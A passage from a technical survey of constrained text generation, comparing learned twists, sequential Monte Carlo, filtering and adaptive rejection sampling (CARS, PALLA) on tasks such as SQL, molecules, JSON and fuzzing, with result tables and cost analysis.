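In further experiments, Zhao and colleagues drew single outputs without resampling and measured the KL divergence between each proposal and the target. The toxicity task used the classifier's probability as a graded potential. In the sentiment task, GPT2-Medium continued "I bought this" as a one-star review. In the infilling task, the model wrote 15 tokens that had to lead into 10 given tokens.

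They also tested two methods that train a proposal directly and produce no twist. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(target‖proposal), and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, minimises KL(proposal‖target). Each cell gives KL(proposal‖target) first and KL(target‖proposal) second, in nats.

| Method | Toxicity | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
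| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

On sentiment, contrastive learning came closest to the target in both directions. On toxicity, it was roughly level with DPG, while PPO did best on the measure it optimises and worse on the other. A proposal can score well on PPO's objective while missing some kinds of target output, and the other measure detects these omissions.

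On infilling, DPG did clearly better than every twist. Exact positive samples are easy to get for this task. The program generates 25 tokens from the model and treats the last 10 as given, so the first 15 are an exact draw from the target for that ending. DPG learns from these samples alone, whereas contrastive learning also needs negative samples, which it can only approximate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available, and contrastive learning when they are not.

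By the exponential rule for importance sampling given earlier, a KL(target‖proposal) of 1.07 nats requires about three draws, 4.90 nats about 130, and 8.87 nats about 7,100. None of the learned proposals made infilling easy, even with a small model and short texts.

### Learned twists since 2024

Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, used the same story model with a graded toxicity potential under which only 0.06% of drafts were accepted. They kept sampling fast by using a small network for the twist. Contrastive learning worked poorly because so few samples carried any signal. They therefore trained the language model on SMC's outputs, learned a new twist for the changed model, and repeated the process, adjusting the potential each time to keep the original target.

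Two rounds brought the outputs' toxicity closer to the target's, but KL(target‖proposal) fell only from 7.97 to 7.03 and then 7.02. Since the potential never exceeds 1, an acceptance rate of 0.06% implies that KL(target‖unmodified model) is at most about 7.4 nats. The first learned proposal, at 7.97, was therefore further from the target than the unmodified model was. A proposal can produce toxic stories more often and still have a high KL divergence if it makes some of the target's stories very unlikely. The 2024 result on rare outputs therefore does not hold for every potential and every twist network, even with the same story model.

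*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses a modified contrastive loss in safety training. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it, which becomes rarer as training succeeds. The paper's method trains a second model as a proposal for low-reward outputs, weights its samples towards the target distribution, and lowers the probability of those samples under the main model. The target changes as the main model improves, so the method keeps training the proposal.

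They tested models with 135 million and one billion parameters on outputs of up to 20 and 100 tokens. The method needs about twice as many samples per step, so they gave it half as many updates. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of bad outputs than either standard training or a version that drew its low-reward samples from the main model. They caution that a model that rarely produces bad outputs may give the proposal too little to learn from, and they leave larger models to future work.

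Two 2026 papers estimate how often a model produces rare harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling from a proposal model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* requires no training and samples from the original model, but allocates more samples to informative prefixes during generation. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) applies learned twists to diffusion models, which refine a whole sequence over several steps. Its twist is a small output layer added to the pretrained model, so it barely increases sampling time.

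Researchers have used scores written as programs with larger models than Zhao and colleagues used with learned twists. McCurdy and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards one to six grammar constructions at a time, from a set of 29, using scoring programs written by GPT-5.4. They compared the results with an earlier system that used a separate FUDGE classifier for each construction, trained on labelled examples. The earlier system produced the required constructions 69.1% of the time on average. SMC with the scoring programs averaged 67.5% with four particles, 71.6% with eight and 78.1% with 32.

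SMC used more computation than the FUDGE system, which generated only one output per request, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the scores. The written scores needed no labelled data, but McCurdy and colleagues had to revise the programs for eight of the 29 constructions by hand after early runs showed low accuracy.

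## Accuracy and running time compared with filtering complete outputs

Masks, weights and prefix scores add computation that filtering complete outputs avoids. In tests that included writing database queries, molecules and short programs, SMC was more than twice as accurate as filtering on some tasks and no more accurate on others. The difference depends mostly on how often the model fails and how early a program can detect the failure.

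### How to count the cost

Papers usually compare methods by the number of drafts or particles, but a particle takes more computation than a draft because the program also checks it during generation. Tokens are a better measure of the model's work if the count includes those in rejected drafts and dropped particles. Methods that generate the same number of tokens can still need different numbers of model calls, because one call can compute next-token probabilities for a whole batch of prefixes. Ten particles that advance together through 100 tokens need 100 calls, while ten 100-token drafts generated one after another need 1,000.

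The methods differ far more in the number of constraint checks they make than in the number of tokens they generate. In a talk on their paper, Loula and colleagues counted one check per complete output for filtering, and one check per vocabulary entry per token for masking. The table counts checks this way for outputs of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 entries.

| Method | Tokens generated | Constraint checks |
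|---|---|---|
| Filtering ten complete drafts | 1,000 | 10 |
| One draft with full token masking | 100 | 10 million |
| SMC, ten particles, unmodified model as proposal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| SMC, five particles, tokens proposed by AWRS | 500 | about 1,000 to 1,500 |

The last row is based on two or three checks per token, which is typical of AWRS, a method that rejects individual tokens instead of masking the vocabulary. Specialised grammar software can do many of the ten million checks at once.

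Running time and memory matter most to users, but both depend on hardware and software. A slow Python checker can make a method look worse than it would in an optimised system.

Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of a sampler. Even a sampler that reproduces the target distribution exactly is only as accurate as the target, which can include valid SQL queries that answer the wrong question. If 60% of the target's probability is on correct queries, using more drafts or particles won't raise that sampler's expected accuracy above 60%.

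### Seven methods on four tasks

Loula and colleagues added the components of SMC one at a time and measured each combination. They masked tokens with a grammar on three tasks. They used no grammar for Python because the model rarely broke its syntax. Each task also had a check that could run on partial text but was too slow to run on every possible next token.

| Task | What the model writes | Task check | Score |
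|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | The goal of a block-stacking plan, in a planning language | Simulates a known plan and compares the result with the goal so far | Match with the correct goal |
| Molecules | A drug-like molecule in SMILES, a text notation for chemistry | Tests whether the partial molecule is chemically valid | Drug-likeness, from 0 to 1 |
| Data science | Python code | Runs the finished statements on a test case and looks for errors | Passes the tests |
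| SQL | A database query | Tests whether the columns belong to the queried tables | Returns the right result |

The experiments used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters for the data science task and one with 8 billion for the other tasks. The weighted methods used ten particles, and each reported figure is the expected score of one output sampled in proportion to its weight.

| Components | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
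|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking, weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Masking, weights, resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Masking, task check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Masking, weights, task check (importance sampling) | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| Masking, weights, task check, resampling (full SMC) | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

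The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.02 either side of the SQL figures and up to 0.06 either side of those for goal inference.

Full SMC scored highest on every task, but the component that helped most varied by task. The task check helped most in goal inference and molecules, where adding it to masking raised the score by about 20 points. Weights helped most in SQL, where they added almost four points with or without the task check. Adding weights to the task check made no significant difference in goal inference or molecules.

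### What resampling added

The last two rows differ only in resampling. Resampling added 16 points in goal inference, 17 in molecules and 6 in data science, but only 0.2 in SQL, well within the margin of error. The model already writes valid SQL about half the time, so ten complete queries nearly always include several valid ones. A SQL query also lists its columns before its tables, so the task check can't rule out a wrong column until much of the query is finished.

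A second pair of rows also isolates resampling, without the task check. In goal inference, resampling appears to raise accuracy from 0.083 to 0.401, but only from 0.037 to 0.052 with a 1-billion-parameter model. The larger gain is hard to explain because both methods have the same target, so their accuracies should converge as the number of particles grows. Instead, between five and 50 particles, accuracy fell from 0.106 to 0.069 without resampling and rose from 0.310 to 0.595 with it. Either importance sampling is still very far from the target at 50 particles, or something besides the grammar influenced the resampled runs. The last two rows of the table are therefore the safer guide to what resampling adds.

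Loula and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5, 10 and 50 particles, this time using an 8-billion-parameter model for data science as well. Each cell lists the three scores in that order.

| Task | Importance sampling | Full SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | 0.216 / 0.257 / 0.393 | 0.319 / 0.419 / 0.611 |
| Molecules | 0.411 / 0.404 / 0.389 | 0.552 / 0.577 / 0.569 |
| Data science | 0.204 / 0.223 / 0.218 | 0.224 / 0.285 / 0.292 |
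| SQL | 0.611 / 0.618 / 0.626 | 0.620 / 0.620 / 0.622 |

SMC reportedly matched or beat importance sampling with a tenth of the particles on three tasks, and with a fifth to a half of them in goal inference. The evidence is strong for molecules, where five SMC particles scored 0.552 and 50 complete outputs scored 0.389. The reduction means little for SQL because neither method gains much from extra particles.

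Data science is the most direct comparison with rejection sampling. With no mask and a pass-or-fail check, importance sampling is the same as rejection sampling with a fixed budget, so extra drafts can help only on prompts where every earlier draft failed. Going from ten drafts to 50 did not help, yet SMC with ten particles scored about seven points higher than filtering 50 drafts. SMC may have solved problems for which far fewer than one program in 50 runs without error. It may also have departed from the target distribution in a way that happened to favour correct programs. The average scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

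The data-science check also needs a test case, even though it detects only crashes and not wrong answers. A user without example inputs could not use it.

### Is the gain due to a better approximation of the target?

Loula and colleagues tested whether the more accurate methods were also closer to the target by estimating log Z − KL(sampler‖target) from 100 runs of each method. Because log Z is the same for every method on a given prompt, a higher value means a smaller divergence. Z differs between prompts, so they could not average the estimates across prompts and chose one representative prompt per task.

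Masked outputs without weights were significantly further from the target on all four prompts. Resampling brought the outputs significantly closer in goal inference and data science but made no significant difference in SQL or molecules. This matches the accuracy results for every task except molecules, where resampling raised the score by 17 points without a measurable change in divergence. The estimates support the link between accuracy and closeness to the target but do not establish it in general, because they cover only one prompt per task.

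The weights also help indicate which answers are right. Loula and colleagues grouped outputs with the same meaning, added up the weights in each group and compared each total with the answer's score. With full SMC, the correlation was about 0.8 for goal inference, molecules and SQL, and 0.37 for data science in Python. A program could therefore use the total weight as a rough measure of confidence, though less reliably for Python code.

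### Small models and the price of the checks

SMC can also make a small model competitive with a larger one. Ten particles from a 1-billion-parameter model take roughly as much arithmetic as one output from an 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model with full SMC scored 0.125 in goal inference and 0.517 on molecules, compared with 0.086 and 0.189 for one masked output from the larger model. On SQL, the smaller model scored lower, at 0.348 compared with 0.559. In data science, the 8-billion-parameter model with SMC scored 0.285, and the unmodified 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.213.

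The task checks took an average of 0.3 milliseconds per token for molecules, 7 for data science, 11 for goal inference and 31 for SQL. Loula and colleagues describe this overhead as minimal, partly because the checks run on CPUs, which cost less per hour than GPUs. The checks can still noticeably lengthen a user's wait. At 31 milliseconds per token, they take about 1.2 seconds for a 40-token query, while an unmodified model of the same size took 0.79 seconds to write a whole query in the experiments of Lipkin and colleagues. Resampling did not improve accuracy on SQL, so a user could run the SQL check once per finished query and lose little accuracy.

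Loula and colleagues also tried the resampling scheme of Lew and colleagues, which selects particles without replacement. On SQL it scored 0.607, compared with 0.620 for ordinary resampling. The confidence intervals overlap, and SQL is a poor test of resampling schemes because resampling made no difference there.

### Accuracy and time on five tasks

Lipkin and colleagues compared filtering and SMC more directly, by filtering drafts from the unmodified model. They replaced the data science task with two others, generating JSON documents that follow a given schema and generating strings that match a complicated text pattern. In these two tasks, an output counted as accurate if it satisfied the constraint, whereas the SQL constraint covered only syntax.

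Each cell lists accuracy (drug-likeness for molecules), then seconds per example. The program for the masked draft rejects single tokens, as AWRS does.

| Task | One draft | One masked draft | Filtering, 10 drafts | SMC with checker as twist, 10 particles | SMC with AWRS, 5 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | 0.032 / 1.07 | 0.180 / 0.77 | 0.205 / 4.55 | 0.479 / 3.20 | 0.528 / 2.62 |
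| JSON | 0.683 / 2.37 | 0.781 / 3.78 | 0.845 / 6.24 | 0.866 / 6.31 | 0.903 / 10.51 |
| SQL | 0.530 / 0.79 | 0.569 / 1.07 | 0.600 / 2.76 | 0.596 / 2.89 | 0.608 / 5.33 |
| Molecules | 0.150 / 0.52 | 0.568 / 0.58 | 0.539 / 1.96 | 0.549 / 2.04 | 0.568 / 1.52 |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 / 0.10 | 0.993 / 0.13 | 0.781 / 0.28 | 0.796 / 0.20 | 0.990 / 0.36 |

Goal inference is the clearest success for SMC. The model rarely gets the goal right by itself, and simulating the plan can expose a wrong goal before the text is complete. SMC with the unmodified model as proposal was more than twice as accurate as filtering and took 30% less time. Filtering generated every draft to the end, even if its first line was wrong. A program that abandoned failed drafts early and started new ones would narrow this gap, but Lipkin and colleagues did not test one.

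On SQL, the three methods that use several outputs are equally accurate within the margin of error. Parys and colleagues needed 2.06 drafts per valid query with a similar model, so ten drafts are more than enough. Most of the remaining errors are valid but wrong queries, which a syntax check can't detect. Filtering is the fastest of the three, and SMC with AWRS takes almost twice as long despite using half as many particles.

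JSON falls in between. SMC with AWRS was about six points more accurate than filtering but took four seconds longer. Generating ten drafts instead of one added 3.9 seconds, or about 0.43 seconds per extra draft. At that rate, filtering could have generated about 20 drafts in the time SMC took, which would probably have closed some of the accuracy gap.

For pattern matching, SMC with the unmodified model as proposal barely improved on filtering, even though the checker rejects a prefix as soon as no match is possible, which should suit SMC. A probable reason is that the model sometimes puts nearly all of its probability on forbidden tokens. All ten particles then fail at the same step, leaving none to resample. Masking avoids this, and a single masked draft was right 99.3% of the time in 0.13 seconds, so resampling is unnecessary here with the better proposal.

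The molecule results can be compared with those of Loula and colleagues, who used the same model, data set and validity check. Their importance sampler scored 0.404 with masked outputs, whereas filtering unmodified outputs scored 0.539 here. SMC with the checker as twist scored 0.549, only a point more than filtering. The prompts and other details may differ between the two papers, but the 17 points that Loula and colleagues gained from resampling are probably not a good estimate of SMC's advantage over rejection sampling. A single masked draft did as well as the best SMC method in less than half the time.

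SMC can improve most on rejection sampling when the model often fails, checks can detect failures early, and some particles still pass each check.

### Why parallel particles are cheap

In these experiments, ten particles took far less than ten times as long as one because, as Lipkin and colleagues explain, the GPU computed next-token probabilities for all of them in one batch. A model with 8 billion parameters occupies about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. To compute one next token, the GPU must read all of these parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic for a single particle. With ten particles, the GPU reads each parameter once and uses it ten times. Extra particles therefore add little running time until the arithmetic or the memory for their cached prefixes becomes the limit.

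This saving applies to both particles and parallel drafts, but it depends on the GPU having spare capacity. On a busy server, batches are already full of other users' requests, so ten particles take ten places that other requests could have used. Token count is therefore the right measure for a company that pays for a fully loaded GPU, while running time is a reasonable measure for someone running a model alone on one machine.

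### The cost of waiting

SMC must compare the particles before resampling, so every particle has to wait for the slowest one. This is true even if the program resamples only when the weights are uneven, because checking that requires all the current weights. Rejection sampling generates its drafts independently, so they don't have to wait for each other.

Suppose a check usually takes 1 millisecond but takes 20 milliseconds one time in ten, and each of ten particles has its own processor core. Checks for one particle would average 2.9 milliseconds per token. But SMC waits for the slowest of the ten checks at each token, and there is a 65% chance that at least one is slow, so the average wait is 13.4 milliseconds per token, or 1.34 seconds over 100 tokens. If the ten drafts were independent, the checks would take about 0.29 seconds per draft on average, and typically about 0.38 seconds for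 the slowest.

When checks are fast and regular, waiting can add little to the running time. On SQL, JSON and molecules, SMC with the checker as twist took 1–5% longer than filtering the same number of drafts. Those figures include all the ways SMC adds or saves time, so they do not measure waiting alone. Lipkin and colleagues wrote their programs in plain Python without much optimisation, and the percentages could be higher or lower on a faster system.

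Comparing particles less often reduces the number of waits but can make each one longer. If the program resamples at the end of each line of code, a particle that finishes a short line has to wait for any still generating longer ones. When particles are spread over several machines, copying one to another machine means sending its cached vectors or computing them again. Independent drafts can be generated on any machine, and only the finished texts need to be collected.

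Filtering and SMC usually cannot show text to the user while the model is writing it, because the program has not yet chosen which output to return. SMC can, however, safely show any opening text that all the particles share. Masking alone can show every token immediately, which makes it attractive for chat applications even where it is less accurate.

### When another model writes the program

SMC needs a program for each new kind of task, and none of these timings include the time spent writing it. In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) had a large model, GPT-4o, write the program. Given a request, GPT-4o writes a short program in LLaMPPL, the library from Lew and colleagues, which then steers a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. If the program crashes, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again.

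The requests combined several constraints. Some asked for a sentence of an exact length with given words in given positions, and others asked for poems with a fixed structure, shopping lists within a budget or travel plans. The programs could insert a required word directly, mask tokens that would exceed a character limit, or remind the small model how much of the budget was left. The rejection version generated complete outputs and checked them only at the end. All three sampling methods were limited to 32 outputs or particles.

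The table gives the share of valid outputs, followed by a coherence score out of ten from another language model.

| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.04 / 9.00 | 0.60 / 7.78 | 0.08 / 8.72 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.11 / 8.61 | 0.79 / 8.21 | 0.25 / 9.02 |
| Importance sampling | 0.87 / 5.30 | 0.80 / 6.25 | 0.38 / 5.65 |
| SMC | 0.81 / 5.71 | 0.88 / 7.45 | 0.42 / 6.38 |
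| GPT-4o alone | 0.24 / 9.08 | 0.87 / 9.27 | 0.25 / 9.40 |

SMC beat rejection sampling on all three sets of tasks, by 70 points on sentences. Importance sampling did even better on sentences without any resampling, so the large advantage there comes from the proposal, in which a program inserts the required words and counts the characters so that the text is valid by construction. The small model alone succeeds in only 4% of attempts. If every sentence task had that acceptance rate, 32 drafts would include a valid one 73% of the time. Rejection sampling succeeded 11% of the time, which suggests that most of the small model's successes came from a few easy tasks.

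Resampling mainly made the text more coherent. SMC scored 0.4 to 1.2 points higher on coherence than importance sampling because it dropped particles in which a forced word fitted badly. Rejection sampling scored higher still, but its scores include invalid outputs, which can score well if they are fluent, even when they ignore the request. On the sentence tasks, nearly all of its outputs were invalid.

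Resampling can also make outputs less likely to satisfy the constraint. In one task that involved writing sentences with required words, validity fell when Grand and colleagues used more than eight particles. The program proposed words using a prompt that listed the required ones, but weighted them using a more general prompt that made those words improbable. A particle therefore lost weight whenever it wrote a required word, and resampling after each word tended to drop it. Resampling only after a required word has appeared would avoid the problem, but GPT-4o usually wrote programs with one-word steps, even when given an example of a better program.

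Grand and colleagues ran the reasoning model o1 once per task, and it produced valid outputs 95% of the time on sentences, 99% on paragraphs and 82% on puzzles. With steering, a very small model came fairly close to o1 on sentences and paragraphs but not on puzzles.

### Grammar practice for language learners

McCurdy and colleagues also used one model to write scoring programs and another to generate the text, in this case for English grammar practice. GPT-5.4 wrote usable programs for 1,218 of the 1,222 skills in a standard list. With these programs and 16 particles, Llama 3.1 8B produced the required construction 88.7% of the time at the easiest level and 74.6% at the hardest. When GPT-5.4 wrote the replies itself, it achieved about 95% at both levels.

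Only the smaller experiments compared SMC with rejection sampling. They measured, for example, the share of replies with the required construction when the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model was given a detailed prompt.

| Drafts or particles | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 36.0% | 69.6% | 82.4% |
| SMC | 58% | 95% | 98% |

This table overstates the benefit of steering. With one particle, SMC samples text from the unmodified model, just as rejection sampling does with one draft, so resampling can't explain the 22-point difference in the first column. The scoring is a more likely cause. When no draft passed the grammar check, rejection sampling returned nothing and scored zero, while SMC could still return a reply that the judge, another language model, accepted. This probably also explains some of the difference at four and eight particles.

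Improving the prompt helped more than extra drafts did. With a basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 32.0% of the time with one draft and at most 72.8% with up to 32 drafts. With a detailed prompt that included examples, one draft succeeded 92.8% of the time, which left SMC little room to improve. A new prompt changes the target distribution, but a language tutor has no reason to preserve the distribution of replies to the basic prompt.

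The study also checked whether SMC is fast enough for conversation. Learners read about 70 to 90 words of English per minute. Every model tested generated more than 100 words per minute with up to 32 particles, except Llama 3.1 8B, which fell to 60 words per minute with 32 particles. That model used about 39 GiB of memory with 16 particles, close to the limit of the 40 GiB GPU. The small Qwen model could run without a GPU and needed 2.3 GiB of RAM for one particle and 5.0 GiB for 32. Rejection sampling can generate drafts one at a time, using only as much memory as one draft needs, so on a phone or a cheap laptop it can save memory by taking longer.

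## Rejection sampling that remembers invalid prefixes

Plain rejection sampling doesn't record invalid drafts, so it can draw the same invalid text many times. Constrained adaptive rejection sampling (CARS), which Parys and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, stores the invalid continuations it finds and sets their probability to zero in later drafts. It still samples exactly from the target distribution, but often needs far fewer drafts than plain rejection sampling.

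### How the prefix tree works

CARS keeps a tree of prefixes and gives each prefix s a number U(s). This is the probability that the model, continuing from s, avoids every invalid prefix stored so far. At first the tree is empty and U is 1 everywhere. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a draft, giving each next token v the probability p(v | s) × U(sv) / U(s).
2. At every prefix the draft passed through, find all the next tokens that the constraint forbids. Set U to 0 for the texts they would produce.
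3. Update U along the draft's path, from its end back to the empty prefix. The new U(s) is the sum of p(v | s) × U(sv) over all next tokens v.
4. If the draft is valid, return it. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

Step 1 uses the target's next-token formula, with U replacing Φ*, the chance that a prefix leads to a valid output. U(s) is never below Φ*(s), because every valid output avoids the stored prefixes. As the tree grows, U(s) moves closer to Φ*(s). Valid drafts also add to the tree, since they pass through prefixes that have forbidden continuations.

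Adaptive rejection sampling, an older method, stores only the text that failed. AWRS applies the same idea to single tokens. Lipkin and colleagues credit the idea to Gilks and Wild (1992) and Mansinghka and colleagues (2009).

Parys and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grammar for sums such as 1+0+1. The model puts a probability of 0.3 on tokens that cannot start a sum, and 0.45 on 0. After 0, it puts 0.55 on forbidden tokens and 0.45 on +. After 0+, it puts 0.45 on a second +, which is forbidden. Suppose the first draft begins 0++. Adaptive rejection removes only that beginning, which has a probability of 0.45³, or 0.09. CARS also removes the forbidden tokens at the two earlier positions:

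0.3 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.45³ = 0.64

(The paper gives the total as 0.63.) The remaining probability is 0.36, so the next draft is about 2.8 times as likely to be valid as the first. After adaptive rejection, it would be only 1.1 times as likely.

In the two-token example, the first draft is usually Ay. After CARS stores Ay as invalid, U is 0.01 for A and still 1 for B, so the next draft starts with B 92% of the time and is valid 91% of the time. CARS needs 2.0 drafts on average for its first output, compared with 10.1 for plain rejection sampling.

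### Why the outputs stay exact

If we multiply the token probabilities from step 1 along an output x, the intermediate values of U cancel. Any output that avoids the stored prefixes therefore has probability p(x) / U₀, where U₀ is the value of U for the empty prefix. U₀ is the same for every valid output, so accepted drafts follow the target distribution whatever the tree contains. Successive outputs are also independent, even though they share a tree.

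A draft is valid with probability Z / U₀. Z is fixed and U₀ can only fall, so the acceptance rate can only rise. It reaches 1 if the tree covers all the invalid probability. Parys and colleagues also prove that the expected probability removed never increases from one draft to the next. A user can therefore stop adding to the tree once the gains become small and keep drawing exact samples from the fixed tree.

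As with early stopping, the checker may miss invalid prefixes but must never reject a prefix that has a valid completion. If the checker is too slow at some positions, CARS can skip the check there and remain exact.

The program must also let drafts fail. An earlier method called ASAp stores invalid prefixes in a similar tree but draws every output with token masking, which distorts its early outputs.

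### Measured savings

Parys and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Spider database queries, molecules and fuzzing. Fuzzing finds bugs by running a program on many variations of a few example inputs. In these tests, the language model writes the example inputs. The table also includes a variant of CARS that stores only invalid first tokens.

| Method | Spider accuracy | Drafts per Spider query | Drafts for 100 molecules | Drafts for 100 XML files |
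|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rejection | 0.576 | 2.06 | 793 | over 2,000 |
| Adaptive rejection | 0.574 | 1.39 | 220 | over 2,000 |
| First tokens only | 0.573 | 1.86 | 765 | 893 |
| CARS | 0.578 | 1.11 | 183 | 440 |
| Token masking | 0.525 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| SMC with AWRS, ten particles | 0.567 | 10.00 | 1,000 | not run |

On Spider, CARS reduced failed drafts from 1,092 to 112 over 1,034 questions. The first draft for each question comes from the unmodified model, so at least 89% of first drafts must have been valid. The failures under plain rejection therefore came mostly from a small group of hard questions, which took about ten or more failed drafts each.

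The molecule figures are averages over three chemical classes, and nearly all the savings come from one class, acrylates. CARS needed 277 drafts for acrylates. Plain rejection did not find 100 valid acrylates within its limit of 1,000 drafts, and Parys and colleagues extrapolated that it would need about 2,100. For the other two classes, CARS needed 108 and 132 drafts, and plain rejection needed 105 and 139. The figure of 220 for adaptive rejection is doubtful, because the paper's results for the separate classes average about 370.

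Much of the gain on XML came from the first token. Models often begin with a phrase such as "The solution is" instead of the required text, and removing invalid first tokens alone cut the number of drafts to 893. Plain rejection sampling can get the same benefit by masking invalid tokens only at the first position. Every draft starts from the same empty prefix, so this mask multiplies the probability of every valid output by the same factor and causes no distortion.

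Exact sampling also produced better test files than masking. After an hour of fuzzing, files from CARS had covered about 7,985 lines of the XML parser's code, compared with 7,115 for files from masking. For a JSON parser, the figures were 3,230 and 2,870.

The savings shrink when the model rarely breaks the constraint. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, plain rejection needed 1.15 drafts per Spider query and CARS needed 1.03. On acrylates, where the larger model still made many errors, plain rejection needed 432 drafts and CARS needed 198.

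### Comparing drafts with particles

In the table, SMC appears to need about nine times as many generations as CARS on Spider, but this counts each of its ten particles as a generation and keeps only one result. Lipkin and colleagues used five particles in their own tests of AWRS, which would halve the count. Particles also run in one batch, so ten take much less than ten times as long as one. For the molecules, a user could keep several particles from each run and collect 100 molecules with fewer than 1,000 generations, although the results would no longer be independent.

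The number of drafts does not reflect all the computation and memory CARS uses. At each new prefix, CARS checks the whole vocabulary, which is practical with specialised grammar software but not with a slow checker written in Python. AWRS avoids this full check. The CARS tree also takes memory because each node stores two numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Median memory use was 431 megabytes, but one planning task needed 285 gigabytes. Stopping the tree's growth after 100 samples would have kept that task to about 2.5 gigabytes.

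A new prompt changes the model's probabilities, so CARS has to start a new tree. CARS therefore saves the most drafts when a user wants many outputs from one prompt, as in fuzzing. For a single output, it can save drafts only if the first draft fails.

The accuracy figures are too noisy to show that CARS is better than SMC on Spider. CARS scored only 0.011 higher, and the standard deviations over four runs are about 0.01 to 0.015. With Qwen2.5-14B, CARS scored 0.013 higher than plain rejection even though both sample from the same distribution, so a difference of this size can arise by chance. However, SMC scored 0.005 to 0.011 below plain rejection with all four models tested, so there may be a small real difference. The gap of about five points between masking and the exact methods is much larger than the noise.

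Parys and colleagues also compared the methods by KL divergence, measured from the unconstrained model p rather than from the target. On Spider, the divergence for CARS was 3.2 times lower than for masking and 2.07 times lower than for SMC with AWRS. On molecules, it was 1.8 times lower than for SMC. These ratios do not show how much closer CARS is to the target, because even a perfect sampler would have a divergence of −log Z from p instead of zero.

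The estimates also use only 100 outputs per task. If all 100 are different, the estimate is the average of −log p(x), minus log 100, so a sampler that returned only the model's most probable valid outputs would score better than an exact one. These figures therefore add little to the proof that CARS is exact.

### Where pruning fails

CARS can use what it has stored only when a later draft reaches the same prefix. In the earlier example, an output has ten checks, and the model passes each with probability 1/2. If the checks fall on ten consecutive tokens of a fixed template, with only one token allowed at each position, CARS fails at most once per position and needs six drafts on average, compared with 1,024 for plain rejection. But if each check follows a passage of free text that the model rarely repeats, nearly every draft reaches new prefixes, and CARS also needs close to 1,024 drafts.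 SMC with 20 particles still needs only 200 segments.

The same problem arises when a program can check a constraint only late in a draft. In the earlier example of a token required at position 20, each failed draft rules out continuations of just one 19-token prefix among a vast number. SMC does not help in this case either.

CARS also performs poorly when the model gives valid outputs almost no probability. Parys and colleagues first asked for database test files that had to contain the line "set ::timeout 60000", which the examples in the prompt did not include. Plain rejection produced no valid file in 2,000 drafts, and fewer than 0.1% of the drafts from CARS were valid.

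They then replaced this with an easier requirement, but the task remained hard when the prompt included the grammar. With Qwen2.5-7B, no exact method collected 100 valid files within the limit of 2,000 drafts. The paper's text reports the same for Qwen2.5-14B, although its detailed results list about 1,883 drafts for CARS. With Llama-3.1-8B, CARS reached the limit, while the variant that stores only first tokens needed about 1,560 drafts. This is hard to explain because CARS stores everything the variant does and more, so its acceptance rate should be at least as high.

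SMC might do better on these tasks, but Parys and colleagues could not run AWRS with ten particles on any of the fuzzing grammars within the memory and time they had. The comparison between CARS and SMC therefore leaves out the tasks where plain rejection did worst.

### Constraints without a grammar

Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, extend CARS to requirements that no grammar captures, such as requiring that a program compile. Their method, PALLA, collects a model's failed outputs and prompts a larger model to write short filters that detect the same errors in a prefix. One filter for MLIR, a language for compilers, rejects any text that uses an operator MLIR does not have. CARS then treats a prefix as invalid if any filter rejects it.

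For TypeScript code, PALLA learned 132 filters for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They raised the share of programs that compiled by over 60%, to about the level of the unconstrained Llama-3.1-8B. However, a filter may reject some valid outputs. For example, one bans any answer that starts with a space, because Qwen's answers that started this way were almost always empty. PALLA tests each filter on a sample of valid outputs to keep such losses rare, but the result is no longer an exact draw from the target distribution.

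### A Markov chain of masked outputs

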